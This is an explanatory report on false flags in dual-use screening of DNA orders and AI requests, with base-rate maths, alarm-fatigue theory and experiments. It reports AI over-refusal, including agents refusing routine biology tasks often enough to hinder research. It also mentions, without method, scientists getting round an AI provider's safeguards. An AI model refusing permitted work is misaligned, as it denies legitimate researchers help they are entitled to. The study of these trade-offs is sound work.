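# False positives in dual-use content screening and their effect on safety compliance

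## What dual-use screening is and why it flags so much legitimate work

Dual-use content is information, requests or materials that can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. The genome of a virus can help one laboratory make a vaccine and another rebuild the virus. A program that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them to break in. Suppliers, including companies that make DNA to order and developers of large AI models, therefore screen what their customers ask for. They stop or examine whatever looks dangerous and let the rest through.

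Both kinds of screen flag many people who are doing ordinary science or security work, which annoys them and slows research. A more serious complaint is that these flags make everyone less safe, because people who keep running into pointless ones learn to ignore, weaken or bypass the safeguard. Whether this complaint is right is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires some definitions.

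### An order for DNA and a question for a chatbot

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a synthesis company as a string of letters and receive the molecule about a week later. Suppose a university group orders the gene for part of a virus's surface protein to develop a diagnostic test. Software at the company compares the order with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA or RNA that a screening rule treats as potentially hazardous. If there is a match, an employee begins *customer screening*, which means checking who placed the order and whether they have a legitimate reason for it. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, written for The Scientist by someone at one of these companies, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system", since the firms agreed on the rules and merely ask one another to follow them.

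The United States is now tightening the rules for part of the market. On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a policy, fully in force from October 2027, under which anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from suppliers that verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the chain. Privately funded buyers fall outside it, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, points out in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

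AI screening is faster and usually involves no employee. A pharmacology student asks a chatbot how a snake toxin lowers blood pressure, or a security analyst pastes in malware and asks what it does. The model may decline, which is an *over-refusal* if its policy would allow the request. A developer may also run a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and can block them independently of the main model. The user then gets either a refusal or a *fallback*, in which a less capable model handles the flagged request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a fallback for biology questions sent to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models.

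### Why harmless and dangerous work look alike

Much of medicine starts with the thing that makes people ill. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work that isolated the parts of snake venom that crash blood pressure in humans. A chemist on that project would ask many of the same questions as a poisoner. Computer security has the same problem, since an analyst who wants to fix a program and an intruder who wants to break into it must both first find the hole. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore classifies the search for vulnerabilities as "ambiguous", which means that it is clearly about cybersecurity and possibly defensive, but is blocked anyway.

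DNA screening can flag legitimate work because dangerous and harmless bacteria share housekeeping genes, which both need for basic metabolism. In 2024 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) held workshops on screening with DNA companies and the US standards agency NIST. The resulting report, *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), notes that the federal definition of a sequence of concern at the time, which relied on the closest match to a regulated organism, included many housekeeping genes, although they pose no hazard. Asimov Press notes that a database built from whole pathogen genomes would also flag harmless mitochondrial proteins. Some standard laboratory parts also come from viruses. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports that common parts of this sort made up 0.45% of the sequences in more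 than 150,000 real orders screened with one tool.

Some customers need dangerous sequences for legitimate research, and their orders look just like the ones screening is meant to catch. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes the overwhelming majority of uses of synthetic DNA as beneficial and says that legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens. According to EBRC, few customers work on hazardous organisms, and those who do often have years or decades of experience with them.

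These people differ from an attacker mostly in purpose, which does not appear in the sequence or the prompt. Asking about purpose is of limited help because, as Anthropic observes, capable malicious actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The dangerous area seems to be small. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) write that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, with limited areas where an accident or misuse could do large-scale harm. But *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how 52 AI models handle benign and dangerous biology questions, concludes that the threshold between the two still needs better definition.

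### The arithmetic of rare danger

Even a screen with a good sense of that border would produce mostly false flags, for a reason that has nothing to do with biology. Four quantities are needed to see why, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-offending, sets them out formally:

- *Sensitivity* (s) is the share of dangerous items that the screen flags.
- The *false positive rate* (q) is the share of harmless items that the screen flags.
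- The *base rate* (π) is the share of all items screened that are dangerous.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged items that are dangerous. This is what a reviewer with a flag on her desk would like to know.

The first three fix the fourth:

positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Suppose a screen with 95% sensitivity checks a million requests, ten of them dangerous. These numbers are illustrative, and the rate of ten in a million was chosen for easy arithmetic.

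| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests flagged, on average | 9.5 of 10 | 9.5 of 10 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Positive predictive value | about 0.1% | about 1.9% |

If ten requests in a million are dangerous, a screen that wrongly flags one harmless request in a hundred will be wrong in about 999 of every 1,000 flags. Cutting the false positive rate twentyfold still leaves 98 wrong flags in every hundred. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* shows that for half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the screen must be 99 times as likely to flag a dangerous item as a harmless one. At ten in a million, the same formula gives a factor of about 100,000, which at 95% sensitivity allows only nine or ten false flags per million items.

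*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Anthropic classifier system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Neither figure is a measured false positive rate, because both are shares of all traffic and include content that was correctly flagged.

A screen with a low predictive value can still be useful. In the better case above, the screen narrows a million requests to about 510, including nearly all the dangerous ones. A flagged request is almost 1,900 times as likely to be dangerous as one drawn at random. The screen is worthwhile if a second look takes little effort and the potential harm is enormous. Problems arise when a second look takes a lot of effort or doesn't happen.

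Published test scores can hide how many of a screen's flags would be false in use. Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and on such a set the screen with the 1% false positive rate would have a predictive value of 99%. In use, with ten dangerous requests in a million, its predictive value is 0.1%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, notes this problem with its own balanced sets and recalculates its results for settings where harm is rare.

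Designers also set their screens to err towards flagging. EBRC ranks a missed sequence of concern as a greater hazard than a false flag, which is hard to dispute when the missed sequence could come from a pathogen. NIST researchers built a test set of 1,000 sequences, half of concern and half harmless, and proposed that a supplier should catch at least 95% of the sequences of concern and judge at least 75% of the whole set correctly. A supplier could meet both thresholds while flagging 45% of the harmless sequences. The harmless half came entirely from viruses and bacteria, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday orders, but the proposed standard would tolerate far more false flags than misses on this test set.

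### Mistakes and deliberate blocks

People who complain about "false positives" often mean two different things. A *false positive*, or false flag, is a flag on content that the provider's policy was meant to allow. An *in-scope block* is a deliberate block on dual-use content that also stops legitimate users; it results from the policy, not from a classifier error. If the provider allows educational questions and the classifier stops the student who asked about snake venom, that is a false positive. A professional toxicologist who gets the fallback has run into an in-scope block, because as of August 2026 Anthropic still meant to withhold Fable 5's help with toxicology, virology and molecular design. Better classifier training can help the student, but the toxicologist needs a policy change or *verified access*, meaning looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider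 has checked.

A legitimate researcher who is turned away can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or correctly applied the provider's rules. A critic who counts every legitimate researcher turned away will include both cases, while a provider that measures its classifier against its own rules will count only the mistakes. Their totals can differ widely even if both are honest.

Providers also do not consistently distinguish false positives from deliberate blocks. Anthropic defines false positives as cases where a classifier fires on out-of-scope content, but in the same post it applies the term to the results of its decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now use the model to search for software vulnerabilities, which the company was deliberately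 blocking in June. Some of the 60% reduction therefore reflects a change of policy rather than a more accurate classifier.

The hardest case to categorize is what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of requests that are probably benign but that the company lets its classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones slip past. These blocks are best counted as false positives that the provider has accepted in advance. They look deliberate because the company chose the width of the band, but it would let the requests through if the classifier could reliably tell them apart from harmful ones.

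The same disagreement has come up in DNA screening. When NIST tried an early version of its test set on several screening tools, the tools left many harmless genes from regulated organisms unflagged. NIST had expected flags because the federal definition, read literally, covered those genes. The tools' developers were screening for hazard, so they saw no error in results that NIST counted as misses. NIST then rebuilt the set from less debatable sequences.

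### Operators and the people they screen

False positives affect two groups of people differently enough that evidence about one group alone supports few conclusions about the other.

*Operators* run a screen and act on its flags. They include order reviewers at DNA companies and hospital nurses who answer patient-monitor alarms. Part of their burden is time. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* puts the share of DNA orders flagged at about 5% and the time to review one flag at up to several hours, since an expert has to judge the sequence and someone has to verify the customer. At two hours each, the 10,000 false flags in the example above would keep about ten people busy for a year. The company pays for this work and can end up turning down a sale as a result, which *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes as a conflict between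 biosecurity and business. The rest of the burden is psychological. *Alarm fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. An operator with alarm fatigue may, without much thought, *override* a warning, which means dismissing it and going ahead by a route the system allows.

The *screened* are the researchers who order DNA and the people who put questions to AI models. When they are wrongly flagged, they lose time, the answer, or the work that depended on it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested AI agents on both routine biology tasks and concealed threats, found that the agents refused routine tasks often enough to hinder legitimate research. Someone who is wrongly flagged may look for a *workaround*, a way to get the work done that the safeguard's designers did not intend. Or they may move the work to a tool or supplier with weaker screening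 or none, which is *displacement*.

Findings about nurses exhausted by alarms apply fairly directly to people who review DNA orders, but only by analogy to people whom a chatbot has refused. An AI classifier that blocks automatically has no reviewer who could tire, so the immediate burden falls entirely on the people it screens, and a user who gets a refusal isn't ignoring an alarm.

### The claim as a chain

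*Safety compliance* here means that people heed a safeguard, keep it switched on and do their work through it. AI researchers also use "compliance" to mean that a model grants a request, but this report does not use it that way. The claim that over-flagging reduces safety by weakening safety compliance rests on four assumptions. If any of them is false, over-flagging may still be bad for science, but the safety argument fails.

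1. **Screens produce many false flags.** Companies' order records and figures from live AI traffic bear on this most directly. Benchmark tests of AI refusals help too, although they measure how a model treats a chosen set of questions, and real users ask a different mix.
2. **The flags impose a burden.** The evidence here is review hours, delayed orders and refused tasks. In-scope blocks burden people just as much as mistakes do, so a study that counts only classifier errors will understate this link.
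3. **The burden changes what people do.** Experiments can vary the number of false alarms and watch the response, and hospital logs record how staff react to real ones. For the screened, the best evidence would be a record of what people did after a block. Workarounds by people with legitimate jobs do occur: the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on "working scientists" who got round its safeguards, and whom the company did not accuse of intending harm. But some of the safeguards in question were limits on access from certain regions, so the case does not show that false flags drove them to it.
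4. **The changed behaviour makes people less safe.** It need not. A researcher may take an order to a second supplier that screens just as strictly, and a reviewer who quickly dismisses a false flag has made the right call. Hospitals can look for patients who came to harm after staff missed an alarm. Biosecurity has no comparable record to draw on, because the rarity that makes most flags false also leaves very few attacks to count. Test orders are one substitute. Participants in the EBRC workshops discussed having outsiders place risky-looking orders through normal channels to see which ones a company would ship.

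## Theory: how false flags could weaken a safeguard

Designers can reasonably defend a screen that flags a lot of harmless work by comparing the harm from a false flag with the harm from a miss. This argument holds as long as people behave the same way however often the screen stops them. The case against over-flagging depends on the claim that frequent stops change their behavior.

### How small a risk justifies a flag

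Let p be the probability that an item is dangerous, given everything the screen can tell about it. Call the cost of a false flag C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the item through is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so that choice has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good whenever

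(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which is the same as saying that p is at or above the threshold

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) states this rule for machine-learning classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is a million times worse than a false flag, the threshold is one in 1,000,001, so flagging at a probability of one in a million is rational even though almost every such flag will be false. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the example of airport security, where missing a passenger with a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent one.

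The rule also applies where much less is at stake. In Elkan's example of a bank that screens card payments, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, even though the customer is still almost certainly honest.

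*Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematical account of detecting signals in noise, separates how well a detector can distinguish the two from the threshold at which it raises an alarm. If that ability is fixed, misses can't fall unless false alarms rise, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*. A better detector can reduce both. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave volunteers two simulated aids for factory inspection. The weaker aid caught 69% of defective items and wrongly flagged 31% of intact ones, while the stronger caught 87% and wrongly flagged 13%.

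The theory also gives the strength of evidence that justifies a flag. If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula that Douer and Meyer use becomes

β* = ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN)

Here π is the base rate, and β* is how many times more common an item's features must be among dangerous items than among harmless ones for the screen to flag it. If the base rate is ten in a million, as before, and a miss is a million times as bad as a false flag, β* is about 0.1. The screen should then flag even a request whose features are several times more common among harmless requests than among dangerous ones, and it should stop by default any request it has no information about.

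Few designers would accept that, and the result depends heavily on the assumed million, which is a guess about a kind of harm with almost no record. Ling and Sheng note that doubling the base rate has the same effect as doubling the harm from a miss or halving the harm from a false flag. A designer who overlooks half the harm from false flags will therefore set the threshold about half as high as it should be, and one who overlooks all of it will flag everything.

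### When people can leave

The harms that are easiest to overlook come from how people react to screening. Lynn and colleagues treat the share of dangerous items as fixed in their formula for the expected value of a threshold. That is reasonable for a radiologist looking for tumours, because being stricter doesn't change how many patients have them. But researchers and attackers can go elsewhere when content screening becomes stricter, so the share of dangerous items can change.

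A designer could try to include these reactions in C_FP. Suppose false flags change behaviour in ways that cause, on average, one extra miss per 100,000 false flags. C_FP is then at least a hundred-thousandth of the harm from a miss, and the threshold can't reasonably fall below about one in 100,000, ten times the level that seemed rational before. This part of C_FP grows with the harm from a miss, so the size of the catastrophe alone can no longer justify an arbitrarily low threshold.

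A simple model shows how a stricter screen might backfire. A screen can catch only what passes through it. If s is its sensitivity and d is the share of dangerous activity that has moved to unscreened tools or suppliers, then

share of harm prevented = s × (1 − d)

The figures below are illustrative.

| Screen | Sensitivity | Displacement | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 5% | 0.855 |
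| Stricter, nobody else leaves | 0.95 | 5% | about 0.90 |
| Stricter, break-even | 0.95 | 10% | 0.855 |
| Stricter, many leave | 0.95 | 15% | about 0.81 |

When displacement starts at 5%, raising sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.95 is worthwhile only if displacement stays below 10%. The margin shrinks as the screen gets better. Raising sensitivity from 0.99 to 0.995 is no longer worthwhile once displacement reaches about 5.5%.

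The model favours the critics of strict screening by assuming that every displaced attempt succeeds, although an attacker who has to use a worse tool or a less competent supplier may fail. If 47.5% of displaced attempts fail for that reason, the stricter screen in the last row does as well as the original.

The other assumption matters more for the argument about false flags. The d in the formula counts only dangerous activity. Most attackers who leave presumably do so because the screen correctly stopped them or because they expect it to, so fewer false flags would not keep them. The exception is an attacker who starts with harmless questions, finds them blocked and gives up before asking the dangerous one, but this attacker also loses the tool's help.

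A vaccine researcher who stops using the screened tool in frustration does not directly change s or d. Her departure makes the tool less useful and may delay a vaccine, which is a real loss. It reduces security only if it indirectly makes the screen less sensitive or increases dangerous activity outside the screen.

### Routes from burden to lost safety

False flags may lead operators to loosen the screen or switch it off, which would lower s. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that check software for flaws, cites human-factors research in which "disuse", the neglect of a useful automated aid, often follows from false alarms. But a changed setting doesn't prove a loss of safety, because a DNA company that stops flagging housekeeping genes has improved its screen. To show that false flags weakened a screen in this way, an investigator would need records showing that operators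 loosened the settings in response to them, and test items known to be dangerous that the screen caught before the change and missed after it.

A DNA company with no legal duty to screen may also decide never to start, because reviewing flags is expensive. Software fees or customers' worries about secrecy could also deter it. If companies started screening when a more accurate tool appeared, and these other factors stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that false flags had deterred them. The safeguard would be weaker only if dangerous orders reached the companies that don't screen.

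Legitimate customers who leave screened suppliers could keep unscreened ones in business. Attackers are too few to support a company by themselves, but a few hundred annoyed laboratories might, and attackers could then use the same service. This is probably the most plausible way that losing honest users could raise d. It is hard to demonstrate, because someone would have to show that the unscreened supplier gained legitimate business after a competitor tightened its screen, that attackers used it, and that it would otherwise have closed or offered a worse product. A supplier that attracts customers with low prices would exist regardless of the screen.

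Honest users who stay but expect a false flag may describe their work vaguely or disguise it, which makes concealment a poorer sign of bad intent. Suppose half of all attackers disguise their requests and one honest user in 1,000 does. Attackers are then 500 times as likely as honest users to disguise a request. If false flags lead one honest user in 100 to do the same, attackers are only 50 times as likely. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a study of office workers and computer security, makes the general point that widespread rule-breaking creates "noise" in which signs of attack are hard to detect. To show this effect in dual-use screening, a study would have to find that concealment rose among people known to be legitimate after a screen became stricter, and that the screen became measurably worse at picking out attackers.

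The last route involves well-meaning people who make mistakes. A student might order a sequence that is more hazardous than she realises, and a reviewer at a screening company would ask her about it. But if pointless delays have already driven her to a company that doesn't screen, nobody will ask. If people who had left went on to have accidents or near misses of a kind that the screen would have caught, that would support this explanation. Kirlappos and colleagues describe a similar case in an office, where an employee copied data to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker than following the policy, then deleted the copy. They list this under a "false sense of security", since the employee thought deletion was protection enough.

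### Crying wolf, and trusting silence

Whether operators would loosen or neglect a screen depends on how people respond to warnings that are usually wrong. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the false alarm effect, his term for the idea that a false alarm makes the next warning less credible, so people respond to it more slowly or not at all. One chapter covers attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarm, which a screening provider could also try.

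According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, operators can learn a system's positive predictive value from experience, because they see how often its alarms turn out to be right, but they can't learn its sensitivity or false positive rate this way. They may then respond in either of two ways. In *extreme responding*, a person heeds every alarm if the predictive value is above a personal threshold and none if it is below. In *probability matching*, a person heeds about 80% of alarms if about 80% are correct. The two patterns lead to nearly the same behavior when dangers are rare. If one flag in 1,000 is right, the probability matcher heeds one in 1,000 and the extreme responder probably heeds none.

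Extreme responding follows the same threshold rule, but the operator weighs different consequences from the designer. The designer considers that a miss could lead to an epidemic. A reviewer with a full queue may compare two hours of work with the small chance that anyone will blame her for a bad decision. Both can calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same flag, so telling operators that they are irrational is unlikely to help. Giving them more time, or more responsibility for the outcome, would change the calculation.

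An operator's response to an alarm also depends heavily on whether she can check it against other information. If she can, she may act on it at once, ignore it or check it first. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often when alarms were right about half the time, and least often when alarms were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. DNA companies employ reviewers to check flags, so the cry-wolf theory predicts quick, superficial reviews more than unopened flags. A company that counts only completed reviews would not notice that they had become superficial.

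Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, distinguished between compliance and reliance, a distinction that Breznitz's idea lacks. He suggested it in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Compliance*, in Meyer's sense, means acting on an alarm, which is narrower than safety compliance. *Reliance* means trusting that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm and getting on with other work. An operator may show a lot of one and little of the other. Under Meyer's theory, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while misses should mainly reduce reliance.

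When dangerous requests are rare, an operator learns from experience that flags are usually mistaken and that unflagged requests are almost always safe. She would learn the second even if the screen didn't work. The earlier example screen, with its 1% false positive rate, leaves about 990,000 of its million requests unflagged and misses half a dangerous one on average, so an unflagged request is dangerous about once in two million cases. If the screen never flagged anything, the rate would still be only ten in a million. If Meyer is right, false flags will make the operator dismiss flags without making her any more watchful about the requests the screen lets through.

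Researchers disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. Manzey and colleagues cite some experiments that support Meyer, and others in which false alarms affected both. If false alarms weaken reliance, operators who trust a screen less may examine unflagged items more carefully. That would offset part of the harm if they had time and could recognise danger unaided.

### The compliance budget and shadow security

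A theory about effort fits a researcher turned away by a chatbot better than a theory about warnings does. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The main factors were the burdens and benefits compliance would bring the individual, and those the individual thought it brought the organisation. Beautement and colleagues argue that people follow the rules up to a point, after which compliance declines. They advise managers to treat this willingness as a limited budget and use it where it matters most.

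On this theory, a block uses up patience whether or not it is a mistake. Burdens from separate safeguards also add up, so a tolerable screen may fail because a badly designed login system has already used up users' patience. Behaviour may also change abruptly, because doubling the number of false flags might have no effect while users still have patience and a large effect once it runs out. A short trial could then easily miss the effect of false flags.

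Later work looked at what people do when official rules are too demanding. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, attributes rule-breaking to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Kirlappos and colleagues then examined 118 interviews at one multinational company and found that staff who care about security but think they can't follow the policy make up their own version of it, a practice they call *shadow security*.

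All 118 interviewees understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 described security mechanisms that blocked their main task, and 43 reported responding with unapproved practices. Slow technical support led 38 to devise their own arrangements, and 13 of the interviews mentioned staff using colleagues' accounts while they waited for access. Another 37 wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, then took some precaution to protect what they had written.

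Kirlappos and colleagues also argue that burdensome security creates a negative attitude that discourages people from following other rules, even ones that take little effort. In the interviews, however, 19 participants said they had behaved securely because a measure required almost no effort or fitted into something they were already doing. Both observations are consistent with people having a limited budget of effort for compliance.

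The study is at best suggestive evidence about false flags. The participants volunteered through a company newsletter and described their own conduct, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these practices are elsewhere. Their complaints included slow networks and too many passwords, which have nothing to do with classifier errors. The researchers did not measure whether shadow security led to more breaches. The interviews do show that well-meaning people use workarounds and tell themselves they are still being careful.

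Kirlappos and colleagues also consider technical controls that staff can't get around. They write that these controls may prevent shadow security but cause resentment and widen the divide between users and security staff. An AI classifier that blocks automatically resembles such a control, but a chatbot user may be able to switch to a competitor's product in seconds, while an employee can't easily change employers over a blocked file. In theory, displacement is therefore more likely with AI screens than in an office.

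### Telling the theories apart

Fewer false flags should improve behaviour under both the cry-wolf theory and the compliance budget, so comparing behaviour before and after a provider improves its classifier can't distinguish between them. A better test would change one thing at a time. Suppose a DNA company cuts the time per review from two hours to ten minutes while the share of false flags stays the same. Under the budget theory, reviewers should follow the procedure more faithfully. If only credibility matters, they should be as dismissive as before. Now suppose the company keeps the number of flags and the time per review constant but raises the share of flags that are correct, for example by adding test orders that reviewers should catch. Credibility should recover while the burden stays the same.

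Recording how operators respond to flags measures compliance in Meyer's sense, but not reliance. To measure reliance, an experiment also has to include dangerous items that the screen leaves unflagged and record whether operators find them.

Shadow security, in which people replace an official safeguard with their own, makes it harder to count how many people abandon safeguards. A laboratory that stops using a supplier that screens orders might ask its own biosafety officer to examine each order instead. The supplier would record a lost customer, even though the laboratory had replaced one check with another. How much safety the laboratory lost would depend on how well the officer could spot a dangerous sequence.

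## Experiments on false alarms and field checks of their results

In laboratory experiments, people who have experienced many false alarms respond to later alarms less often or more slowly. Results outside the laboratory are mixed. American air traffic controllers seem to cope with collision alerts that are wrong about half the time, while tornadoes kill more people in parts of the United States where false warnings are common. Nearly all of this research concerns warnings, which people can ignore. The closest experimental parallel to blocking content is a hospital drug-alert trial, which an ethics board ended early.

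### Cry-wolf effects in the laboratory

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, and the rest took an all-or-none approach. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind this work, found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly changed how often students responded.

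Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true misses many real ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a student can't tell which, responding to a random quarter catches only a quarter of the real ones. She would make more correct decisions by ignoring every alarm (75% instead of 62.5%), but she would catch no real ones.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went out of range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group of eight had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm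 caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| Help with the gauge | Average time to report a failure | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Alarm that was always right | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Alarm with 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
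| Alarm with 32 misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The alarm that gave 32 false alarms never missed a failure, but students who had it were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. Few of them ignored the alarm. They reported 93% of the failures it announced, and Dixon and colleagues think they were slow because they checked the gauge before responding. They also wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms, which accounts for much of their lower accuracy.

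False alarms also affected what students did when the alarm was silent. Their joystick work was worse even before any alarm had sounded in a trial, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. This contradicts the simplest version of Meyer's theory, in which false alarms make people doubt alarms but do not change their trust in silence. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people consider the whole system unreliable. In this experiment, the students did worse at both tasks, so any extra watchfulness did not make up for the damage.

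The cry-wolf effect also appears when people have time to think. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Participants received a large penalty if unsalted roads froze. They followed the advice less, and made worse decisions, when the aid had produced more false alarms. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the study had 354 participants and the effect was significant but moderate.

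LeClerc and Joslyn also found that slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but telling people the probability of freezing improved their use of the advice and their decisions. If the same holds for screening, a provider that slightly reduces its false flags shouldn't expect users or reviewers to behave differently.

### When people can check an alarm

Manzey and colleagues directly tested whether the cry-wolf effect depends on whether people can check the alarms. In four experiments, 256 students worked in a simulated chemical plant where an alarm system monitored the quality of each container of product. In every group, the system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the share of bad containers differed between groups, so the share of correct alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

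The 56 participants in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. When only 10% of alarms were correct, participants eventually responded to about 16% of all alarms. Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Their reasoning was sound, since ignoring such alarms gave them the most correct decisions and left more time for other work.

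In the second experiment, 80 new participants could look at an image that showed whether the container was really faulty. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other work. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, participants checked most of them, although Manzey and colleagues had expected them to stop checking. They made the right decision on 98% of these alarms. The group whose alarms were right nine times in ten made the right decision on only 87%, because its members often trusted the alarm and skipped the check.

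All this checking meant people did less other work. Participants whose alarms were right half the time or less filled about 61 chemical orders, compared with about 75 for participants with equally poor alarms in the first experiment.

Making the check longer had little effect. In the third experiment, the check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment used the shorter check but added a task for another 60 people. The group with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were correct, checking was still the most common response.

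The alarms were equally reliable in the second and fourth experiments, so lost credibility can't by itself explain why people began to ignore them. The extra work must have mattered too, which fits the idea that people have a limited budget of effort. Dixon's students also fit the pattern, since they could check their alarm against the gauge and responded late rather than not at all.

### The near hard-stop drug trial

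Hospital software can respond to a risky prescription with a soft stop, which shows a warning, or a hard stop, which blocks the order. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a "nearly hard stop" as a block that clinicians can lift only in a deliberately inconvenient way. Brian Strom and colleagues tested one there and published the results in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial.

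The block applied to orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so. In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either the existing pharmacist calls or the new block.

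A clinician in the second group who tried to order both drugs saw a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". She could then phone the pharmacy, or lift the block herself by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians entered this reason for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a block as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder after 111 of the 194 blocks, or 57%. In the control group, where the software recorded when it would have blocked the order, they did not reorder in 20 of 148 cases, or 13.5%. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined,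 but the groups still differed at the end.

The researchers also checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and they found four in the group with the block. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Clinicians failed to prescribe preventive doses of it to another patient, who was critically ill. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The block had affected only 52 patients, so it disrupted treatment for about one in 13 of them.

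The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Even so, the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after six months of a planned seven. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the block would work that it worried about the patients who wouldn't get it. After the trial ended, the hospitals abandoned the block, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US government's patient-safety website.

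No one knows whether the block made patients safer overall. Strom and Schinnar write that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many were harmed. The main measure doesn't show whether patients were safer, because it counted a case as a success even when a clinician gave up on a drug that her patient needed.

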